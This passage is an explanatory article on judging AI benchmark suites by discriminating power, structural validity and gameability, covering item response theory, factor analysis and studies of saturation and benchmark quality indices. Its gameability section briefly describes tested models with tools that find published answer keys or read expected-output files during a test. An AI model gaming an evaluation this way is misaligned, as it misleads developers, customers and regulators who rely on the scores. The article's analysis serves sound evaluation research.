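# Discriminating power, structural validity and gameability: how to judge the quality of AI evaluation suites

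## The three criteria and the test theory behind them

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks, with graders and a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI systems. A benchmark is a published suite, such as MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between products. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names them among its indicators of systemic risk. How much people can rely on a score depends on the suite. A useful suite separates stronger systems from weaker ones, has an internal structure that fits the ability it is meant to measure, and makes it hard to raise the score without improving that ability.

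An item is a question or task in a suite. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes. The harness is the software around a model during the test, including its prompts, tools and retry rules. The construct is the ability or tendency, such as mathematical reasoning, that the suite's makers want to measure but nobody can observe directly.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, distinguishes two inferences that people might draw from a result such as 430 correct answers out of 500. The first is that the system would do about as well on more questions of the same kind. The second is that the system has the ability the benchmark is named after, and would show it on differently worded questions, in other formats and in real use. Adding more questions of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of performance on that kind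 of question, but no new reason to believe the system has the ability.

### The table behind a score

Running a suite produces a table with one row for each system and one column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the grader passed the answer and 0 if not. The scoring rule reduces each row to a single number, usually the total or the share of ones. In the invented table below, four systems attempted three algebra problems and three geometry problems.

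| System | Algebra 1 | Algebra 2 | Algebra 3 | Geometry 1 | Geometry 2 | Geometry 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four systems passed Algebra 1 and none passed Geometry 3, so deleting both columns would not change the ranking. *Discriminating power* is how reliably a suite's scores separate systems that differ in the construct, and columns like these add nothing to it.

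Systems B and C tie at 3 with nearly opposite profiles. B solved all the algebra problems and no geometry, while C solved two geometry problems and only the easiest algebra problem. Calling them equal makes sense or not depending on whether mathematics is one ability or two. *Structural validity* is how well the relationships among items and subscores match the structure that the construct should have.

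Suppose D's developer had trained it on the answers to Algebra 2 and Algebra 3. D's row would then match B's exactly, even though D was no better at algebra. *Gameability* is how far a score can rise without a rise in the construct.

Evaluators seldom publish the table of item-level responses. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should, because many faults in a suite don't show up in the total scores. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

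### Discriminating power

Classical test theory, the simpler of two standard approaches, uses the table directly. An item's difficulty index is the share of systems that pass it, so a high value means an easy item. Its discrimination is the correlation, across systems, between the score on that item and the total on all the other items. In the invented table, the four middle items each have a discrimination of about 0.45. Algebra 1 and Geometry 3 have none because every system gets the same score on them, so those scores cannot correlate with anything.

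*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies these indices to 567 MMLU items and 66 models from before November 2023. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, meaning that models with higher scores on the rest of the test passed it more often. Other items had values near zero or negative, meaning that some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them. This can happen when the question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong, or the item tests something the rest of the suite barely covers.

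Both indices depend on which systems happen to be in the table. Replace weak systems with strong ones and the same item looks easier. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the item from the sample. It assumes a latent trait, an unobserved quantity such as ability, which statisticians write as θ and estimate from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The two-parameter version gives the probability that a system with ability θ passes an item:

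P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability θ. A system whose ability equals b passes half the time. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability near b. The scale of θ is a convention, often chosen so that a reference group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The model also yields a measure of how much one response reveals about θ, known as Fisher information:

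I(θ) = a² P (1 − P)

Information is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the response, so it measures how much the expected result changes with ability relative to how much the result varies by chance. The slope at θ is aP(1 − P) and the variance of a pass-or-fail response is P(1 − P), which together give the formula.

For an item with a = 2 and b = 0, a system at θ = 0 has P = 0.5, so the information is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. A system at θ = 2 has P of about 0.982, so the information is 4 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.07. The stronger system is almost certain to answer correctly, so its answer adds almost no information. It would take about fourteen such items at θ = 2 to provide as much information as one provides at θ = 0. The information is also about 0.07 at θ = −2, where the item is far too hard.

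Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that information adds up across items if the answers are independent of one another once ability is fixed. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. A suite of 100 items like the one above therefore estimates the ability of a system at θ = 0 with a standard error of about 0.1, but at θ = 2 the standard error is about 0.38. In raw scores, systems at θ = 0 and θ = 1 would average 50 and 88 out of 100, which is a clear gap. Systems at θ = 2 and θ = 3 are just as far apart in ability but would average 98.2 and 99.8, a gap about as large as the chance variation in the difference between their scores. Test-makers call this loss of discriminating power near the top of the scale saturation. It happens because the systems improve while the suite stays the same.

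Items with a high value of a give a lot of information, but only over a narrow range of ability. An item with a = 1 and b = 0 gives only a quarter as much information at θ = 0 as the steeper item, but more at θ = 2 (about 0.10 compared with 0.07). A designer who wants a suite to last therefore has to spread item difficulties across the abilities of present and future systems, even though many items will then give little information about any one system. Adaptive testing partly avoids this problem by choosing each item to suit the current ability estimate. Stanford AIMS Lab cites work by Truong and colleagues in which 50 questions per benchmark led to decisions about as accurate as those from a full run.

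The choice of model also affects scoring. The Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination, so the unweighted total contains all the information in the table about θ. When items differ in a, the unweighted total loses some of that information, and the best summary weights each item by its discrimination. Most leaderboards still report the unweighted total or average.

Noise between runs also matters, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that 14 of them neither ran the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Readers of such a benchmark cannot tell whether a two-point lead would remain if the models were run again.

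IRT estimates θ from the table, so θ is whatever the items have in common. Even with more data, the formula does not guarantee that this shared quantity is the ability the suite is named after, or that the items share only one quantity.

### Structural validity

Psychologists studied this problem long before anyone tested a language model. In the monograph *Objective Tests as Instruments of Psychological Theory* (1957), Jane Loevinger treated structural validity as a separate part of test theory, alongside the choice of test content. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service included this idea in a broader account of validity. In *Validity* (1989) and *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another.

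Messick's 1995 article divides validity into six aspects: content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential. The structural aspect concerns whether the way a test combines its parts into a score matches what theorists know about how the parts of the construct combine. Messick calls this match structural fidelity, a term he credits to Loevinger.

Structural validity is easy to confuse with two other aspects of validity, content and external. Content validity concerns coverage. A mathematics suite with no probability questions has a gap that experts can find by reading the items, before any system has answered them. External validity depends on correlations with other measures. If two mathematics suites rank systems in unrelated orders, at least one of them has a problem, whatever the pattern of results within each. Structural evidence is the pattern of which items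 systems tend to pass and fail together within one suite. A suite can cover every topic in the syllabus and still combine the topics into a meaningless total.

Salaudeen and colleagues adapt this tradition to AI. They list five main forms of validity (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential) and place structural validity within construct validity. Construct validity also includes convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that tests of different constructs give different results. Discriminant validity is unrelated to discriminating power, which concerns differences between systems.

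Salaudeen and colleagues also start from the claim that somebody wants to make. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is only that a system can answer such questions, accuracy on GPQA measures this directly, and structural evidence is irrelevant. General reasoning ability is much broader than what GPQA measures, so anyone who claims that a system has it must show that the items reflect the several components of reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues judge GPQA's structural validity for that claim unclear. One structural risk they list is rank deficiency, in which scores vary along fewer dimensions than the construct has.

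Theorists disagree about how much of this evidence is required. Messick treats every kind of evidence as part of construct validity, so even a purely practical use of a score depends on what the score means. Salaudeen and colleagues side with Lissitz and Samuelsen, two critics of that view, who argue that the necessary evidence depends on the use. On their account, a competition-mathematics score that reliably predicts performance on linear algebra homework is good enough for that prediction, even if nobody can say what ability it measures. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom takes a stricter position, that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.

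Borsboom's standard is the clearest definition of the three, and Stanford AIMS Lab adopts it. It is also the hardest to check, because many causes can produce the same scores. Structural validity therefore matters most when a score has an abstract name, such as reasoning or safety, and people draw conclusions from that name.

#### One factor or several

The usual tool for checking structure is factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain the correlations between columns. In a one-factor structure every item depends on the same latent trait. Each item has a loading, which expresses how strongly it depends on the trait, and the model predicts that the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Four items with loadings of 0.8 should all correlate with one another at 0.64. (For pass-or-fail items, the arithmetic applies to the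 underlying tendency to pass.)

In a two-factor structure, items 1 and 2 might depend on one trait and items 3 and 4 on another. If all the loadings are 0.8 and the two traits correlate at 0.25, items in the same pair still correlate at 0.64, but items from different pairs correlate at only 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16. The invented table is an extreme case. Algebra 2 and Algebra 3 have identical columns, as do Geometry 1 and Geometry 2, and the correlation between the algebra pair and the geometry pair is zero. Each of these items has a respectable discrimination of 0.45, so the split can't be detected from their discrimination values alone.

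A single total score is well supported when one factor dominates, because every item is then a noisy measure of the same quantity and adding the items averages out the noise. A total can also be reasonable when several factors correlate strongly, because systems that lead on one will mostly lead on the others. When the factors are weakly related, the total mixes different quantities, and its meaning depends on how many items of each kind the designer included. For example, doubling the geometry items in the invented suite would put C ahead of B.

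A simple total score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Messick discusses a placement test that assigns students to remedial algebra or to calculus, where good performance on some algebra skills can mask the lack of others that the course requires. Requiring a minimum score on each skill might place students better. The same would hold for an AI system whose users need code that both works and is free of security holes. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the professional standards for educational and psychological testing call for evidence about internal structure whenever a single total is used to summarize ability.

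The same paper gives an example of what such a check can find. Task 15 of bAbI, an older suite of short reasoning puzzles, is meant to test basic deduction. A typical item states that sheep fear mice and that Jessica is a sheep, along with similar facts, and asks what one of the characters is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by their factor loadings, the clusters largely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, 326 of the 332 "wolf" items fell into another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items made up the third. Deduction would not explain this pattern, but a tendency to name particular animals could, for instance if a model tends to answer "wolf" because wolves are commonly frightening.

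On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the paper found four main factors. They looked more like kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of specialist facts, than like school subjects. This fits the designers' stated aim of testing more reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than the bAbI result. GPT-5 proposed labels for the factors based on the items with the largest loadings. The researchers then revised the labels by hand, and they describe the findings as descriptive.

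Factor analysis cannot settle every question of structure, even with unlimited data. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that two different theories can predict identical correlations. The four items from earlier, with correlations of 0.64 within pairs and 0.16 across them, could reflect two related abilities. They could also reflect one general ability with a loading of 0.4 on all four items, plus an unrelated special ability for each pair with a loading of about 0.69. The general ability then contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to every correlation, and the special abilities add 0.48 within pairs. Whether a suite measures a "general ability" is therefore partly a matter of theory. Only another kind of evidence could decide it, such as an experiment that trains one ability and checks whether the other changes.

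### Gameability

The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, a benchmark stops measuring the original construct when developers optimise models for it. A score depends mainly on the ability being measured when nobody cares about the result, but once a high score brings customers or prestige, people look for other ways to raise it.

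Gameability is a matter of degree, because targeting the score does more damage on some suites than on others. It does little harm if the easiest way to raise the score is to build a better system. But suppose a system that would otherwise pass half of a 100-item suite has memorised the answers to 30 items picked at random. It now scores about 65. On items with a = 2 and b = 0, an analyst would read that as a rise in θ from 0 to about 0.31.

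Messick called the general phenomenon construct-irrelevant easiness. His examples are a reading test whose passage some pupils already know, and a sight-reading exercise that uses a piece some musicians have practised. He also warned that people can dispute what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. So no one can judge how gameable a suite is without first saying what it should measure. Looking up an answer online defeats a test of chemistry knowledge, but it may be the skill that a test of research assistants should reward.

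Scores can rise without ability by three routes, which differ in who or what does the work.

**The developer tunes or selects.** The simplest case is contamination, in which a model is exposed to test items or their answers during training. This can happen unintentionally, since developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where public benchmarks are also posted. A developer can also deliberately train on close imitations of the items, or test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Publishing only the best result inflates the score even when the versions are equally good. If chance variation in scores has a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten equally good versions will score, on average, about three points above their true level.

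**The grader is faulty.** A coding task may have tests so thin that a program passes by returning a fixed value, and a model acting as judge may score long answers above correct ones. The score will then be wrong even if the items are secret and new. Other graders reject correct answers, which lowers the scores of systems that solve the task legitimately and favours systems whose developers have learned what the grader accepts.

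**The tested model looks up the answer itself.** A model with a web browser may find the published answer key, and a model with access to the test machine may read the file that contains the expected output. This can happen even when the developer trained on none of the items and the grader is right to mark the answer correct. The harness strongly affects whether it happens, because it determines what the model can access.

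These problems need different remedies. Fresh, unpublished items prevent memorisation but don't fix a weak grader. A better grader doesn't help with leaked answers, because those answers are correct. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up the answer key during the test, but the key may already be in its training data.

### How the criteria come apart

A suite can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an imaginary coding benchmark with very stable scores. The ranking hardly changes on a second run, and the benchmark passes every check of internal consistency. But its makers copied the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site. The benchmark separates systems sharply, but it does so by their memory for particular solutions.

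A suite can also have a sound structure and still be gamed. In an algebra suite, for example, one factor might explain nearly all the correlations between items, as the theory of the construct predicts. If one of fifty developers obtains the answers, that developer's row in the score table fills with ones, but the other forty-nine rows stay the same. The correlations between items therefore barely change, and a factor analysis of the new table will still find one strong factor, even though the top score is no longer evidence of algebra ability.

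A third suite might consist of three-digit additions that a program generates anew for every test. Nobody can leak the answers, a simple calculation grades them without error, and the items all draw on one skill. But if every current system gets every sum right, the suite has no discriminating power.

Over time the criteria do affect one another. If the answers leak to everyone, all scores drift towards the ceiling and the suite loses its discriminating power. If they leak to only some developers, scores on the leaked items start to rise and fall together across systems, and exposure can appear as a factor in the analysis. A check on one criterion can therefore give early warning of a problem with another, but it cannot replace a separate check, as the algebra suite with its single cheat shows.

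### Gaming as one item on a checklist

*BetterBench* treats protection against gaming as one part of a benchmark's quality. Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 good practices from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. The practices cover a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. A benchmark earns 15 points for each practice it follows fully, 10 for each it follows partly, 5 if its makers mention the issue without addressing it, and 0 otherwise. The team scored 16 benchmarks for foundation models (large general-purpose models) and 8 others. MMLU scored lowest, with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0.

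Three of the 46 practices deal directly with leaks and gaming. The first is to encrypt the test items or to put a unique string in all public files so that developers can filter the benchmark out of their training data. The second is to include a task that can reveal whether a model has trained on the test set. The third is to publish rules for users, such as a ban on training on the test data. A benchmark gets full marks for stating such rules, whether or not anyone can enforce them. Reuel and colleagues note that a benchmark's makers cannot force developers to use the string to filter their data.

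All three practices mainly concern what developers do. A fourth, validating automatic grading, helps against faulty graders, though it is on the list as a matter of sound design. None of the 46 practices addresses models that search for the answers during the test, a gap that is easier to see now than it was in 2024. *BetterBench* does discuss resistance to gaming in general, meaning resistance to attempts to raise performance without improving the underlying capability. It leaves this property unscored, along with other considerations that depend on context or that outsiders cannot easily verify. It also leaves construct validity unscored, because judging it would take experts in each field. A high *BetterBench* score is therefore evidence of careful construction and upkeep, but little evidence that the benchmark measures what its name suggests.

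Other work uses different lists of criteria. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reviews studies of item-level data that examine difficulty, discrimination, the diversity of items, agreement between benchmarks, and how well scores predict later performance. Salaudeen and colleagues treat overfitting to a benchmark and perverse incentives as effects of using the scores, so they place them under consequential validity and have no separate heading for gaming. Making gameability a separate criterion raises the question earlier, when a designer can still change the items, the grader or the harness.

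## How benchmarks stop separating models

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) reports that the best model scored 6.9% when the problems were released in 2021, while the top five models on a recent leaderboard score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Someone choosing among those five learns almost nothing from the scores. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams tried to measure this loss of discriminating power across many benchmarks. They agree on clear cases like MATH-500 but disagree on some others because they compared different groups of models and counted different things as noise.

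### How many items a comparison needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a large imaginary pool of similar items, so a score has a standard error, as an opinion poll result does. For pass-or-fail items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of items passed and n is the number of items. If model A passes 90% of 500 independent items and model B passes 92%, their standard errors are 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.8 points, so the two-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 27% of the time.

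Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power of the test). For that, the benchmark would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 items

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The gap enters squared, so detecting a one-point gap would take roughly four times as many items.

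This calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same items, and models tend to fail the same ones. Miller therefore recommends comparing them item by item. Items that both models pass or both fail give a difference of zero, so the evidence comes from the items that only one model passes. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results halves the variance of the difference, so about 1,600 items are enough. Out of 500 items, B alone would then pass about 26 and A alone about 16. In the extreme case, where B passes everything A passes plus another 2% of the items, about 400 items are enough.

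Miller's general formula separates the sources of noise:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here z₁ and z₂ are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before, and δ is the gap to detect. ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the models' expected scores. σ² is the variance of a model's scores across repeated answers to the same item, averaged over items, and K is the number of answers per item. Repeated answers reduce only the σ² terms. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 items, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

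Items that come in groups add less information than the same number of independent items. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large, as if DROP had about a ninth as many questions.

Saturated benchmarks lose discriminating power because, near the ceiling, the gaps between models' scores shrink faster than the sampling noise. A gap of a given size is still easier to detect there than in the middle of the scale, where telling 50% from 52% would take about 9,800 items.

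### Saturation at the top of the leaderboard

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Their definition leaves out human performance because models can exceed it and still differ from one another.

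To build their sample, they went through 61 reports by large developers from January 2022 to November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final set has 60. For each one they calculated a saturation index S from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n:

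SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index S is close to 1 when the score differences among the top five models are well within the noise. S is 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a range the team labels high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on the formula's decision to divide by √n where Miller would divide by n, which treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 items. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have almost no measured noise. For MATH-500, the formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an S of 0.92, which is "very high". Dividing by n gives 0.7 points and an S of 0.14, which is "low". When they divided by n across the whole sample, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of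 0.92), but only 18% of them kept the same label. The ranking is therefore much less sensitive to this choice than the finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to avoid leaks, has an S of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%, which is stagnation by the team's own definition.

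Age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age remained a predictor in a regression that included the other features. Citation counts did not reliably improve the prediction once age was included. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but partly because the formula for the saturation score, S, includes the number of items, n.

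Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and items written from a template did no worse than the rest. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages, though Akhtar and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the groups they compared differed in age.

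Their most surprising result is that benchmarks with private test items were about as saturated as public ones. The evidence is weak, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The result is still plausible, because private benchmarks can also saturate when developers train on similar items or when models get better at the task. Getting better at the task isn't gaming the benchmark, so the result is little evidence about whether secrecy makes a benchmark less gameable.

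### Spread compared with noise

Developers often need to compare models long before any of them reaches a leaderboard. To choose between training datasets, for example, they train a small model on each and hope the ranking holds for large models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks are reliable for this purpose. Their measure of noise comes from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training:

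signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last checkpoints / mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

The team used models with 60 to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 different datasets, to predict how billion-parameter models trained on the same datasets would rank. They then calculated the share of dataset pairs that came out in the same order at both sizes. Across benchmarks, this share correlated at 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only weakly with signal or noise alone. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, had little noise but also little spread. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, had more spread, but one model's score varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Miller's standard errors account for the choice of items and the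 variation between answers, but not for this variation between checkpoints.

Changing the scoring rule sometimes helped a lot. Small models fail nearly all the problems in Minerva MATH, so pass rates hardly separate them. When Heineman and colleagues instead scored how much probability a model gave to the text of the correct answer, the signal-to-noise ratio for models with a billion parameters rose from 1.9 to 88.6. The share of dataset pairs that small models ranked correctly rose from 51% to 90%. But the new score measures a somewhat different construct, because a model can give the correct answer a high probability without being able to work it out.

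Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, compared 11 finished models on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. Their discriminability score is

DS = (standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

They regard values above 0.4 as good and values below 0.2 as minimal. MATH-500 gets 0.16, and AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, gets 0.74.

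This formula does not include the number of items. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and under the formula any difference counts as meaningful. An unpaired comparison of two models scoring near 30% could reliably detect only a gap of about 33 points or more. AIME 2024 can distinguish a model with 32 billion parameters from one with 1.5 billion, as in this study, but not two close competitors.

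The Benchmark Health Index has a similar weakness. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, took scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and kept 158 benchmarks for which at least three models had results. They measure discrimination with two quantities, which they rescale and combine:

EDR = share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range

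RCV = (90th percentile of scores − 10th percentile) / 100

The threshold here depends on the range of scores, regardless of the number of items. HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, has a perfect EDR of 1.0, based on only four models. Its threshold is less than half a point, so a difference of one item, or 0.6 points, exceeds it.

The choice of models matters at least as much as the formula. Akhtar and colleagues give LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, a saturation index of 0.77 because its top five models are within 3.9 points of one another. Zhu and colleagues rank version 6 of the same benchmark sixth out of 158, with strong discrimination. Both findings can be right, because the benchmark could separate the whole field well but the leaders badly, just as a test item gives the most information about systems whose ability is close to its difficulty.

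### Combined scores for benchmark quality

Both Qian and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues go beyond spread and give each benchmark an overall score.

Qian and colleagues look for items on which a larger model fails and a smaller one from the same family passes, which they call inversions. They compare models only within families because size is a safer guide to ability there. The inversion rate is the number of inversions divided by the number of comparisons, and they turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

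capability alignment = exp(−12 × inversion rate)

A third component, ranking consistency, is the average Kendall correlation between a benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same domain. Kendall's correlation compares how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, so Qian and colleagues rescale it before adding the three together:

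quality = 0.3 × (consistency + 1)/2 + 0.3 × DS + 0.4 × alignment

| Benchmark | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OmniMath | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ARC | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SIQA | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The low alignment of SIQA, a test about social situations, corresponds to inversions in about 12% of comparisons. Qian and colleagues attribute the low alignment to flaws in the benchmark's design. Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions cause inversions, but so does luck. SIQA questions have three options, so a weak model that guesses is right a third of the time. Guesses are rarely right on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If every model fails every item, there are no inversions, so the benchmark gets a perfect alignment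 score of 1.

Zhu and colleagues combine discrimination with headroom and adoption. For both of these they first estimate each model's capability from how often it beats other models on all the remaining benchmarks, with a moderate discount for models that report few results. Leaving out the benchmark under study keeps its own scores from affecting the estimate. Headroom is then

headroom = 0.8 × (1 − capability-weighted mean score) + 0.2 × (1 − mean score projected 30 days ahead)

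Adoption is the square root of the share of all the models' capability that belongs to models reporting the benchmark. The final index is

BHI = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × headroom + 0.316 × adoption

The weights come from a statistical procedure that favours components that vary widely and overlap little with the others.

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Headroom | Adoption | BHI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
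| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 6 |
| ZeroBench (visual puzzles) | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 16 |
| MMLU | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 126 |

Headroom and discrimination are separate properties. AIME 2025 scores are still spread out across the 61 models with reported results, but there is little room left for better models to score higher. But headroom alone is a poor sign of quality. A benchmark with many wrong answer keys has plenty of it, because correct answers to those items are marked wrong.

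As a check, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that are widely considered saturated with a group that developers still use at the frontier. Their average index scores were 0.225 and 0.605, respectively. This supports the index less than the gap suggests, because the team chose the second group for its presence in recent reports, and adoption in such reports makes up almost a third of the index. They describe the result as face validity only. They also found that the rankings changed gradually when they deleted models at random, but developers omit results selectively and are more likely to leave out benchmarks on which their models did badly.

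### Agreement and pruning

One objection to ranking consistency is that it penalises originality. If five benchmarks share a flaw and a sixth avoids it, the sixth will disagree with the others and lose points. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular. They respond by averaging over several widely used ones and adding two measures that need no outside reference.

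In practice, the consistency component barely affects the results. Fourteen of the 15 benchmarks have a consistency between 0.65 and 0.79, and AIME 2024 has the best overall score despite the lowest consistency. A drop in consistency from 0.79 to 0.52 lowers a benchmark's quality score by only 0.04 points. The objection matters more for a benchmark that measures something new. With no correlation to its neighbours, it would lose about 0.11 points compared with a typical benchmark in the set, even if it measured its construct perfectly.

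*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret disagreement between benchmarks. The study tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers. The judges' agreement scores span 13.5 points on MT-Bench, which tests whether they agree with human preferences, and 60.4 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether they recognise correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 went from sixteenth to fifth. Some ranks change because MT-Bench scores are so close together that small differences affect the order, and some because the benchmarks measure different constructs. A consistency score would penalise a benchmark for both, but only the compressed scores are a fault. Agreement between two benchmarks is good evidence when there is an independent reason to think they measure the same thing.

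A similar problem arises when researchers prune a benchmark to its most discriminating items. Qian and colleagues used alignment and discriminability to select about 35% of the items. The shorter versions ranked the models almost as the full ones did, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.93, but a random 35% did nearly as well, at 0.91. The clearer gain was in spread, with discriminability rising from 0.34 to 0.47, though some of this follows automatically from keeping items that large models pass and small ones fail. The team also tested the shorter versions on three models that had played no part in the selection. The gap between the two larger ones grew from 17 points to 28, so the gain isn't only an artefact, though these models belong to the same Qwen2.5 line as some of the originals.

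Removing the items that discriminate least can also narrow what a suite measures. For example, a mathematics suite might have eight algebra items and two geometry items, with correlations of 0.64 between items of the same kind and 0.16 between items of different kinds. An algebra item then correlates at about 0.74 with the total of the other nine items, while a geometry item correlates at only about 0.28, because most of the total is algebra. Keeping the most discriminating items would therefore remove geometry first, even if both geometry items were flawless. The new total would separate models more cleanly, but by their ability in algebra rather than in mathematics as a whole.

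The studies give some reason to worry about this. In Qian and colleagues' pruning, the rankings held up best in mathematics and reasoning (0.96 each) and worst in the knowledge group (0.85), which mixes graduate-level questions with instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full set, and ranked training datasets correctly 2.6 percentage points more often. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate bad questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about seven expected by chance. The case for the 16 subjects therefore rests mostly on their usefulness for choosing training data, and a developer can reasonably use them for that. But they may not measure broad knowledge, which was the reason for having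 57 subjects. Pruning within each subject would protect that breadth but lose some discriminating power.

### Low scores at launch

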